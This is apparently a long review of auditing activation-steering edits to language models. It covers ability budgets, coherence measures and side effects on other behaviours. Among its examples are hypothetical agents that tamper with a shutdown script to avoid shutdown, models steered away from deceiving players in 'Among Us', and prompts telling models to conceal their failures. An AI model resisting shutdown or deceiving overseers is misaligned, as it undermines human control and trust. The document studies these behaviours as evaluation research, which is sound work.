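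The ability results were less stable. When the budget permitted a 1-point loss, the rule returned zero in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 kept their behavioural gain, but only 9 also stayed within the budget on new questions. At 3 points, 55 settings were nonzero and 40 met both conditions. At 5 points, all 56 were nonzero and 43 met both conditions, only three more than at 3 points.

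Results also differed by model. With a limit of 1 point, none of Llama 2's three nonzero settings passed the ability tests, while four of Mistral's five did. With a limit of 3 points, Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14 settings passing, and Qwen2.5 did best, with 12. The benchmark closest to the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag for the other models, so a developer who applied the limit to only one of these benchmarks would have approved some settings that failed on the other.

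Raj then ran the frozen 3-point settings on two tests not used in the selection. GSM8K accuracy fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. In 14 of the 56 conditions, the confidence interval by itself supported a decrease. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.63% on average, or about 0.064 nats per token, and rose more with stronger edits (rank correlation 0.82 with relative strength).

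The GSM8K figure is somewhat uncertain because Raj used only 64 questions, the same ones in every condition. An unlucky choice of questions would affect all 56 results, so averaging would not remove the error. But the direction of the effect is what one would expect, because Raj starts steering where the model begins its answer, and a page of arithmetic leaves much more to disturb than a single letter.

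Passing the protected suite therefore supports only the claim that, at this layer and strength in this model, the edit probably lowers performance on these three benchmarks by less than the budget. It doesn't show that the model kept its mathematical ability, so a developer who cares about mathematics has to include it in the suite.

The gains in behavior are also narrower than they look, because Raj measured them as probabilities on two-choice questions. In free-text answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol scored from 0 to 4, sycophancy still moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when steered down and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but it also fell slightly, to 2.51, when steered up. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steered up or down. Raj did not run this test for survival instinct or corrigibility. A developer who steers a model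 against hallucination could therefore lose up to three points of ability and get a model that hallucinates slightly more.

### How many questions a budget needs

The poor survival rate at 1 point may be due as much to the size of the exam as to the edits. The precision of a measured change in accuracy depends on how many answers *flip*, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) uses this count to compare compressed models with their originals, and the count works equally well for edited models.

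Score each question −1 if the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one, +1 for the reverse, and 0 if nothing changed. The mean of these scores is the change in accuracy. If a share $f$ of the answers flipped, the variance is $f$ minus the square of that mean, which is small enough to ignore. For $n$ questions, the 95% interval then extends on each side of the estimate by about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}$$

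*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same approximation for the variance. If an edit flips 6% of answers on 1,500 questions, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is $1.96\sqrt{0.06/1500} = 0.0124$, or about 1.2 points.

That precision is already good, and it depends on giving both models the same questions. If each model had answered its own random set of 1,500 questions with about 70% accuracy, the half-width would be 3.3 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general because it makes the result more precise with no extra work.

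But a half-width of 1.2 points is still too wide for a 1-point budget. If an edit flips 6% of answers and does no net harm, the edited model has to beat the original by about 0.24 points through luck to keep its lower bound above −1. That happens about 35% of the time on one benchmark, and about 4% of the time on all three if their results are independent. With a 3-point budget, the same edit would pass all three about 99% of the time. Raj likewise warns that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect cautious confidence bounds. If only 1% of answers flip, the half-width is 0.5 points, and a harmless edit would pass the 1-point budget on all three about 92% of the time.

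An experimenter needs $0.06 \times (1.96/0.005)^2$, or about 9,200 questions, to get a half-width of 0.5 points when 6% of answers flip, but the whole GSM8K test set has 1,319. If the model samples its answers at random, asking each question several times reduces the noise in the answers, though not the uncertainty from having few questions. In an example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

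### "No loss detected" and "loss below the budget"

Suppose that after an edit, 50 answers in a 1,500-question test go from right to wrong and 40 go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 0.7 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.6. The interval includes zero, so a researcher could truthfully report no significant loss. But it also includes losses of more than 1 point, so the edit has met a 3-point budget for lost accuracy but not a 1-point budget.

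A small test can miss a large loss of ability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), on grafting beliefs from one model checkpoint to another, includes an ability check of Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If 6% of answers flipped, a measured change of zero would be compatible with a loss of nearly five points. Raj's GSM8K results have the same problem. If a fifth of the 64 answers flipped, the half-width of the confidence interval would be 11 points, so some of the 42 conditions without a supported decrease may well have had large decreases.

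We can conclude that a loss is below the budget only if the whole range of plausible losses is below it. Bhandari and Wade set a rule of this kind before collecting data. They tested whether steering reduces ability more in models compressed to 8 or 4 bits per weight than in uncompressed ones, with a margin of 3 points. The verdict is "Equivalent" if the 90% interval for the difference lies wholly within the margin, "Meaningfully Worse" if it lies wholly beyond the margin on the side of greater loss, and "Inconclusive" otherwise. With 200 GSM8K questions per measurement and five repeats, all the single-model verdicts for sentiment steering were inconclusive. They could call the 8-bit versions equivalent only by pooling three models, which gave a difference of −1.0 points and an interval from −2.6 to +0.7.

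The two kinds of flip are also worth reporting separately, because they can cancel out. If 45 answers become wrong and 45 become right, accuracy is unchanged, but the model is worse for users who ask the first 45 questions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports steering results on 512 problems this way. Steering at more points within a solution changed more outcomes, but mainly increased the number of problems that came out worse.

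### Larger models, reasoning models and agents

Raj's models are small by current standards, and none writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Researchers have taken measurements on larger models, but few have tested their edits against a budget on data they had not used to choose the settings.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) found large losses in accuracy with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that takes a description such as "be funny", finds matching features in a sparse autoencoder and sets their values. Across 14 such descriptions and 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning, accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model lost less, but 12 points is still a large drop for a change of style. The tool chose how strongly to steer with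 no limit on ability loss, so a gentler setting might have reduced accuracy much less.

Herbster and colleagues' results on Llama 3.3 70B are closer to editing a drive, since their targets were honesty and compassion. Adding a fixed vector lowered the MMLU score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. A method that changes only activations on the wrong side of a boundary, in proportion to their distance from it, lowered the score by about 3 points or less. When a prompt told the model to conceal its failures, this method raised the honesty score from 24 to 62 out of 100, while the fixed vector raised it to 75. The weaker edit may explain some of the smaller MMLU loss.

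*The Assistant Axis* (2026) has the most encouraging result. It studies a direction that separates a model's default assistant character from other personas. Keeping activations from falling below a typical value on that direction cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with no reported loss on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro. But the researchers chose the layers and the threshold using those same benchmarks, and they added up the changes across all four, so a gain on one could hide a loss on another. Raj's 1-point settings had also all passed on the data used to select them, but most of the nonzero ones failed on fresh questions.

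How much accuracy reasoning models lose depends strongly on how hard the problems are. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3 models to check their own work less often, having set 2 points as the largest acceptable loss. On the full GSM8K test, the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and lost only 0.82 points. It lost 3.05 points on MATH-500, which is harder, and models of every size up to 235 billion parameters lost between 3 and 7 points on competition problems. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports a loss on hard problems. Steering Olmo 3 32B towards confidence lowered its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 80.8% to 75.8%. Most of this loss disappeared when steering began only after 5,000 tokens, presumably because the early steps matter most.

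In both cases the edit targeted part of the reasoning process, so some loss on hard problems is unsurprising. An edit against shutdown avoidance might not affect self-checking. But the results show that an easy mathematics test can miss damage that a hard one reveals, and GSM8K is now easy for strong models.

Measurements on multi-step agent tasks are scarce. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) notes that the agent-steering methods it surveys were tested only as an on-off switch or as a swap between two tools. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) covers whole tasks and reports that steering five models away from using tools hurt performance more on questions about time and on working out what a user wants than on mathematics. In robotics, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a strong fixed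 edit to a robot's movement height cut task success from 71.4% to 27.4%, and a strong fixed edit to its speed cut success to 1.8%. None of these edits targets a drive such as shutdown avoidance.

Herbster and colleagues come nearest with *Among Us*, a game in which hidden impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from about 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with another. Steering could have this effect by making the impostors honest or by making them less competent. The researchers attribute the change to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduced the model's abilities. But in their own tests of honesty steering on the same model, the method that produced the 95% win rate lowered the MMLU score by about 16 points. The other method lowered it by only about 3, so the 80% figure is better evidence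 that honesty caused the change.

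## Does the edited model still write coherently?

Reading what a steered model wrote as the impostor in *Among Us* can help show whether it became honest or merely less competent. Most ability tests don't measure writing quality, so an audit also has to measure coherence, meaning whether the edited model's answers are grammatical, make sense as a whole and respond to the question.

### How the text breaks down

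The first sign of trouble is often that the steered concept turns up where it doesn't belong. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) recalls an earlier demonstration in which the company turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and made its model Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. With stronger steering, the concept displaces everything else. In an informal trial of Auto Steer in January 2025, a Llama model steered towards creativity was asked for a story about a magical forest and produced a string of disconnected words that kept returning to "ideas".

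Repetition can also build up slowly over a conversation, so a test with one question and one answer can miss it. Herbster and colleagues had a steered Llama 3.3 70B hold ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. With a fixed compassion vector, the share of repeated 4-grams (runs of four words or tokens) within a single reply rose from about 4% to about 18% by turn 9, and judged coherence declined.

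Some edited models fail to end their replies. When Herbster and colleagues raised the compassion vector's coefficient to 4 or more, the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, so most of these were presumably cut off.

In the worst cases, edited models no longer produce language. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) steered eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters to refuse less. After they added a fixed vector to Qwen2.5 1.5B, only 31% of the characters in its answers to English prompts were Latin letters, digits or punctuation. Gemma 2 2B's answers stayed in the Latin alphabet, but 98% of their 4-grams were repeats.

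Coherence also depends on the direction of steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026), a paper on controlling personas, reports that coherence in Qwen2.5 7B collapsed at lower strengths, and more steeply, when steering amplified a trait than when it moved the model towards neutral. This is mildly encouraging for edits meant to weaken a drive, though excessive suppression also degraded the text.

### Why a strong push breaks the text

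The usual explanation for incoherent output is that later layers learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces, and adding a large steering vector moves activations outside that range. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) notes that a steering vector often has to be at least as long as the activation itself.

Each layer rescales an activation to a roughly standard length before using it. If the added vector is twice as long as the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the part that came from the text to 45% of its usual size. Every token also receives the same vector, so two tokens whose activations were at right angles to each other now have a cosine of 0.8 instead of 0. With its tokens so much harder to distinguish, the model might well drift from the question or repeat itself, although this calculation is only suggestive.

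Pushing an activation outside the range that prompts can produce can't be harmful in itself. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random vector does this with probability 1, and extends the result to vectors built from data. The theorem applies even to tiny pushes, which leave the text intact. The damage must depend on how far the activation moves, and perhaps in which direction. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes an effect of distance in its model of steering, so it adds no evidence that distance matters.

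The better evidence that edits harm fluency by pushing activations outside their normal range comes from moving the activations back. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, on a language model's activations. After steering Llama 8B, it uses the diffusion model to pull each activation towards the normal range while keeping its meaning. This improved the trade-off between the strength of the concept and the fluency of the text. Weakening the edit would have improved fluency only by weakening the concept, so the result supports the off-range explanation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the strength of the edit to where each input lies in the normal distribution, and reports coherent text without collapse.

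*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) attributes the loss of coherence to the steering direction instead. A vector built from contrasting examples may carry an incidental topic or writing style, which steering then injects along with the concept. The paper's method suppresses directions that the target shares with other classes. It beat every steering method it was compared with across three models and four domains, and it maintained both the concept and fluency over several turns about as well as a system prompt did. The two explanations are compatible, but the earlier one suggests shortening or correcting the push, while this one suggests finding a purer direction.

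Dang and Ngo propose a more specific cause, a change in the activation's length. Adding a vector usually changes that length, so they instead rotate the activation within a plane, and only at layers where harmful and harmless prompts fall on opposite sides of the refusal direction. Averaged over all rotation angles, 2% of Gemma 2 2B's 4-grams were repeats, compared with 82% under Angular Steering, an earlier rotation method. Perplexity stayed below their alarm threshold at every angle on all eight models.

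Dang and Ngo's results are impressive, but their explanation is wrong. They say that Angular Steering distorts the length of activations, but its formula preserves length. The formula replaces the part of the activation that lies in the steering plane with a part of equal length at a chosen angle, and leaves the rest unchanged. Take an activation with components (3, 4) in the plane and 12 outside it, which has length 13. Angular Steering to 90 degrees changes the components in the plane to (0, 5), and Dang and Ngo's rotation by 90 degrees changes them to (−4, 3). The length is still 13 in both cases. Their proof shows that the Angular Steering formula can change an activation when the angle is zero, but they wrongly infer from this that its length changes.

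Angular Steering rotates every token to the same angle, which erases differences between tokens in that plane, while the new rotation preserves them. Angular Steering also edits every layer. Either difference could explain the gain in coherence. Directional ablation produced only 1.4% repeats on Gemma 2 2B even though it shortens activations, but it was much less effective at its target. Dang and Ngo ran only one test that changed only the formula, and they reported its effect on refusal, not on coherence.

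### Measuring coherence

Researchers often compute the perplexity of the edited model's text under another model, usually the original. Repetitive text can get a very low (good) perplexity because a loop is easy to predict. If the scoring model assigns a probability of 0.1 to each of 20 opening tokens and 0.99 to each of the 480 tokens in a loop, the perplexity is 1.11, far lower than for good prose. Dang and Ngo name three small models whose perplexity spiked most under the earlier rotation methods. Gemma 2 9B is not among them, although 99% of the 4-grams it produced under Angular Steering were repeats.

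Perplexity also penalises the change the experimenter wanted, because the original model assigns low probability to text that expresses a new attitude. Herbster and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the original model a system prompt that asked for the desired behaviour. Even so, when they used their more selective methods on Qwen3.6 27B, the steered replies were about as improbable as the unedited model's dishonest ones, although a judge scored the steered replies at 92 or 93 out of 100 for coherence. Perplexity therefore reflected the content of the replies as well as the quality of the writing. It also covered only the first 50 tokens, so it would miss repetition that started later.

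A judge model can score the coherence of an answer as a whole. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints a widely reused prompt that has the judge score coherence from 0 to 100 "in the context of the question", independent of other traits. Judges don't fully separate coherence from those traits. In Herbster and colleagues' tests, unedited Llama scored 94 for coherence when prompted to be compassionate and 88 when prompted to be dismissive. Their instructions to the judge counted relevance as part of coherence, so curt replies may have lost marks on relevance.

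An average coherence score can hide the worst answers. Under honesty steering on Llama, the reported uncertainty around mean coherence rose from 0.2 to between 1.2 and 1.4 on the same 112 scenarios. This suggests that steering made some answers much less coherent and barely affected others.

Fluency and relevance need separate scores. A model asked whether it consents to being unplugged might write a polished paragraph about saving electricity, and a judge that checks only grammar would pass it. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports both scores. Steering gave a mean relevance of 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting baselines, and a coherence of 49.3 against about 88. A test of whether answers obey formal rules, such as a word limit, cannot replace a relevance score. *Steering at the Source* used IFEval, which checks such rules by program, and its score did not reflect the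 early stages of breakdown.

The easiest measure to compute is the share of answers that hit the token limit before finishing. It would have caught the runaway compassion replies on Llama, but it would have missed the failure on Qwen3.6 27B, where a strong fixed vector destroyed coherence without making replies longer. If the limit is tight, the measure also counts good long answers as failures.

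Other simple counts also miss some failures. Only 18% of Qwen2.5 1.5B's 4-grams were repeats when most of its output was in the wrong script, and a script check would have found nothing wrong with Gemma 2 2B's output. File compression catches both failures because patterned text shrinks more. Qwen's output shrank to 22% of its original size and Gemma's to 3%, compared with 72% and 49% under Dang and Ngo's own method. But short texts barely compress, so a one-line refusal scores better than a good essay. A sensible audit would use both a repetition count and a judge that is given the question, and have a person read the lowest-scoring answers.

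### Anthropic's 2024 study and what followed

In October 2024, Anthropic studied the trade-off between steering strength and damage to the model's abilities in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model since superseded. From the millions of features found by a sparse autoencoder, the researchers chose 29 related to social bias and political ideology. They steered the model by adding a constant amount of each feature's direction, set by a "steering factor" between −20 and 20, a range they call arbitrary. They tested the model's abilities on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions.

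For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well at settings between −5 and 5, which the researchers called the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside that range. At extreme settings, the answers also became worse and less relevant, sometimes to the point that the model was unusable. The researchers judged this by reading sample outputs and did not score coherence.

They then looked for changes in bias within the band, using BBQ, a question set that tests for reliance on social stereotypes. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%, although the feature does not necessarily respond to text about age. On political questions, an anti-abortion feature increased anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

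More encouragingly, setting a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 reduced the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, while accuracy on the bias questions held steady. But the gender and abortion results show that turning up a feature can have side effects even within the range where the model keeps its abilities. The researchers concluded that a feature's label, which describes the text that activates it, does not reliably predict what happens when someone turns the feature up.

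They acknowledged that all the tests were multiple-choice, that sampling ten answers per question left noticeable noise, and that the steering acted on the user's question as well as on the reply. They suggested that adding a constant may create internal states that are "ungrammatical" to the model, an informal version of the off-range explanation.

Later work on steering with sparse autoencoders was mostly discouraging. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering Phi-3 Mini towards refusal made it refuse more safe prompts and lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so the extra refusals don't explain the lower scores. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that sparse autoencoder features may help detect a model's reliance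 on demographics, but steering with them was of marginal use on realistic tasks.

The informal Auto Steer trial measured coherence directly. It tested ten styles, such as "be professional", with 30 prompts each on two Llama models, and GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 1 to 5. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, while asking for the style in the prompt left coherence roughly unchanged. Using both together made the style about 0.4 points stronger than prompting alone but brought back the loss of coherence. These figures come from a week's work and one small judge model, so they are only a rough guide.

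### When broken text counts as success

When a model can only act on a drive if it is competent, damage to the model looks like a successful edit against that drive. Suppose a test gives an agent a task, warns it that its machine is about to be switched off, and counts how often it interferes. To interfere, the agent has to notice the warning, find the shutdown script and alter it. A model that can only write "the the the" will do none of this, so it gets a perfect score for accepting shutdown.

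The two Gemma models stopped writing coherently after Dang and Ngo added a fixed vector to them. The models scored 0% or 1% on all five ability tests, and at least 97% of their 4-grams were repeats. Refusal phrases appeared in 0% of their answers, so the edit was a complete success by a simple phrase count. The safety classifier PolyGuard labelled every answer harmful, while HarmBench, another classifier, labelled none of them harmful. When Dang and Ngo read the answers behind inflated PolyGuard scores, they found that PolyGuard was flagging garbled text as unsafe.

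The remedy is to score the target behaviour only among coherent answers and to report how many answers were incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) does this in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a narrow intervention makes a model behave badly across many topics. An answer counts only if it is harmful and scores above 50 out of 100 for coherence. At steering strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one was harmful, which means that the edit had done little. At strength 3, only 63 answers were coherent. At strength 5, only 4 were, so the count could not have exceeded 4 however much the edit had changed the model's behaviour.

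Discarding incoherent answers can bias the comparison, because the remaining answers are not a random sample. Suppose the original model accepts shutdown on 50 of 100 prompts. The edited model answers 60 of them coherently and accepts on 45 of those, a rate of 75%, which is 25 points above the original's overall rate. But if the original accepted on 40 of the same 60 prompts, its rate there was 67%, and the gain is only 8 points. Any number of the 40 discarded answers could have been acceptances, so the edited model's rate on all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. An experimenter should fix the coherence threshold in advance, compare both models on the prompts the edited model answered coherently, and treat an edit that makes many answers incoherent as untested.

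### Comparing edits at equal coherence

Two edits are easier to compare when each is applied at the highest strength that keeps the text acceptable. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the most honesty or compassion while keeping coherence at 90% or more of the level the unedited model reaches with a good system prompt. Every row in the table below except the first uses a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour. Each cell gives the score for the target trait, with coherence in brackets.

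| | Llama 3.3 70B, honesty | Llama 3.3 70B, compassion | Qwen3.6 27B, honesty | Qwen3.6 27B, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, good prompt | 93 (95) | 81 (94) | 94 (95) | 83 (95) |
| Unedited, bad prompt | 24 (94) | 25 (88) | 31 (94) | 20 (91) |
| Fixed vector | 75 (89) | 78 (87) | 80 (93) | 71 (95) |
| Move to target | 77 (87) | 75 (91) | 66 (92) | 77 (95) |
| Mirror | 62 (89) | 71 (95) | 54 (93) | 78 (95) |

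The last two methods act only on tokens whose activation falls short of a boundary $m$ along the trait direction $u$. "Move to target" shifts all of them to one fixed value on the far side. "Mirror" reflects them across the boundary:

$$h' = h + 2\alpha\,(m - h \cdot u)\,u \quad \text{if } h \cdot u < m$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is an exact reflection.

At equal coherence, the fixed vector produced more honesty than mirroring on both models, but mirroring produced more compassion on Qwen. The fixed vector is the simplest method, and it looks competitive on single answers alone.

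On Llama, the fixed vector and mirroring tied on coherence under honesty steering, but the fixed vector lowered the MMLU score much more. A model can evidently lose much of its accuracy and still write well, so a coherence threshold can't replace an ability test. The fixed vector also led to the most repetition over long conversations, and its performance dropped sharply with small changes in layer or strength.

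Steering only the reply's activations, not the prompt's, barely improved coherence. On Llama, coherence rose by about 2 points, while honesty fell to between 38 and 42. Whichever positions they steer, experimenters should choose the steering strength before measuring effects on other behaviours, because a model that writes gibberish will score strangely on all of them.

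## Which other behaviours changed along with the target?

Once an experimenter has found an edit strength at which the model still writes well, the next step is to check for *cross-effects*, which are changes in behaviours the edit did not target. For example, an edit meant to reduce shutdown avoidance might also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and this would not show up in its MMLU score or the quality of its prose.

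### An audit of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, audited 67 behaviours in three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). They chose the behaviours in advance and did not drop any to fit the results. The list covers general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety, and includes empathy, use of analogies, asking clarifying questions and strictness of refusal.

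Ong and colleagues first built a steering direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They counted a behaviour as steerable only if its direction moved that behaviour's own score the intended way, which left 52, 52 and 47 steerable behaviours in the three models. The others stayed in the audit because steering a different behaviour could still change them.

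The audit then used six sets of 16 prompts written to give the behaviours a chance to appear. The sets covered ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and requests on the borderline of harm. For example, "Book me a flight" leaves out the date and destination, so a model that tends to ask clarifying questions has a reason to ask one, whereas a request for a poem would not show whether that tendency had changed.

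For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths, positive and negative, at which the text did not degenerate. They sampled four answers to each prompt at five evenly spaced strengths within that range, giving 20 answers per prompt and about 128,000 per model. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

The last step turns the scores into one number for each pair of behaviours. For a steered behaviour $i$, another behaviour $j$ and a prompt $p$, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against the steering strength. With $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ for its slope, $P$ for the number of prompts (96) and $w_i$ for the width of the range of strengths, the cross-effect is

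$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose steering towards thoroughness at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives average initiative scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 points per unit of strength and the strengths span 4 units, so the cross-effect is 0.4 points.

This number measures the change from one end of the range to the other. Steering in only one direction starts from the unedited model, in the middle of the range, so the change would be about half as large, or 0.2 points in the example.

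### Telling side effects from false alarms

The audit of Gemma-3-4B compared each of 52 steered behaviours with 66 others, for a total of 3,432 tests. If steering had no side effects, the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 172 significant results. A developer who edits one drive and checks 66 other behaviours should likewise expect about three false alarms.

One solution is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here the threshold would be about 0.000015, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but also hides many real effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects, in this case to 5%. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

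$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

with $q = 0.05$, and reports the first $k$ results. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so three results survive. Without correction four would have passed, and with Bonferroni only one.

On Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 of the 3,432 pairs survived, and at most about 56 of those should be false alarms. Across the three models, between 33% and 50% of pairs survived, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every steered behaviour. When Ong and colleagues recomputed the results separately on each half of the prompts, at least 99% of each half's 100 largest effects had the same sign in the other half.

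Most of these effects were small. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points from one end of the range to the other, or perhaps 0.10 to 0.13 points from the unedited model. But some were large. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative by 1.09 points. The number of side effects ranged from 9 for steering that model's detection of harmful intent to 36 for steering initiative.

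Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength. This rules out that the judge's scores drift whenever anything disturbs the model slightly. But the check was small and used a single random seed, and random vectors usually have little effect on a model's output anyway.

A bigger worry is that the judge may not measure the behaviours named in its labels. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (rank correlation 0.93), but agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours, starting from a language model's draft ratings and without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours. Agreement was perfect for detection of harmful intent, but the correlation was as low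 as 0.30 for some other behaviours. Each of these comparisons used about 20 answers, so the figures are rough.

Ong and colleagues treat every pair that fails the significance test as having no effect. That is reasonable for mapping the main interactions, but a developer should not use the same rule to approve an edit for release. The audit could not reliably detect changes smaller than about 0.10 to 0.12 points, and the correction for multiple tests makes it easier to miss a real change. For the few behaviours that matter most, such as refusing harmful requests, it is better to set a limit on acceptable change in advance and require the whole confidence interval to fall within it, as with a capability budget.

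### One large pattern and many smaller ones

Each edit had twenty or thirty side effects, but many of them are the same change measured under different names. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the cross-effects in all three models. At one end of this pattern, the model shows more initiative, gives more examples and explains ideas step by step. At the other, it writes punchy copy and answers only what the user asked.

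The number of behaviours that change significantly is a poor measure of how many separate things went wrong. If an edit against sycophancy also made a model terse, an audit could record a dozen side effects that all came from the terseness. Ong and colleagues estimated that the cross-effects had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 when they shuffled the entries.

The pattern remained when Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length, so it doesn't simply reflect the judge giving longer answers higher marks. Length by itself explained no more than 19% of the variation in cross-effects. The pattern didn't come from the choice of behaviours either, since the largest pattern in the same 67 scores explained only about 10% of the variance on answers from the unsteered models.

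About half of the significant side effects stayed largely the same after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern. On the two Gemma models, most of the change in the core safety behaviours was outside the pattern, while on Qwen2.5-7B most of it was within the pattern. A developer who noticed only that the edited model had become more talkative could miss a separate change in what it refuses.

### Side effects that run in opposite directions

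Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs like this in 18% to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other. Most of these pairs also passed a stricter test that required both effects to be reliable.

The cosine between two steering directions $u$ and $w$ is the same in either order, so using it to predict side effects gives the same prediction for how steering along $u$ affects the behaviour linked to $w$ and for the reverse. If the two effects have opposite signs, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

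Steering towards behaviour A can raise behaviour B even when steering towards B lowers A, because the direction added to produce a behaviour need not match the weights that determine how strongly it appears in the answer. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and steering adds (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so the cosine between the two directions is 0. Suppose also that the strength of A in the answer depends on the activation through the weights (1, −0.5), and the strength of B through (0.4, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.4, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5.

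Opposite signs only partly explain why cosine similarity predicted cross-effects poorly, since at least 74% of the mutual pairs had matching signs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in cross-effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of five variants explained 23%. Raj also found a weak link between cosine similarity and cross-behaviour effects.

Ong and colleagues' own forecasting method uses the distinction in the toy example. They recorded the activations and judge scores for between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, without any steering. From these they trained a linear probe $r_j$ to predict the score for each behaviour from the activations at a later layer. They also fitted a matrix $W$ that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. The forecast is

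$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

where $v_i$ is the steering direction. $W$ carries the steering vector forward through the network, and the probe estimates how much the result looks like behaviour $j$.

For steering directions new to the method, forecast and measured side effects had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine. Measurement noise would have limited even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91. The forecast is clearly better than cosine at ranking side effects but still far from accurate. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because replacing the predicted change in activations with the real one improved the results only a little.

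The method does better at predicting whether a behaviour will rise or fall. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity got nearly as many signs right where both methods applied, and the difference of 1 to 4 points was within the noise. The method's practical advantage is that it also covers behaviours with no working steering direction.

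A developer could use these forecasts to decide what to test first, but not which tests to skip. The 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects contained only about a fifth of the largest real effects. Even testing the top half would have missed about a third of them.

### Which safety behaviours are most easily disturbed

A list of everyday assistant behaviours gives little attention to honesty, bias or moral judgement. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for these out of 18 datasets. It covers nine areas:

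- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, meaning agreement with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, meaning reliance on stereotypes
- hallucination that contradicts a supplied text
- hallucination of facts that have no source
- social behaviour, such as sycophancy or needlessly prolonging a conversation
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which includes avoiding common misconceptions
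- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

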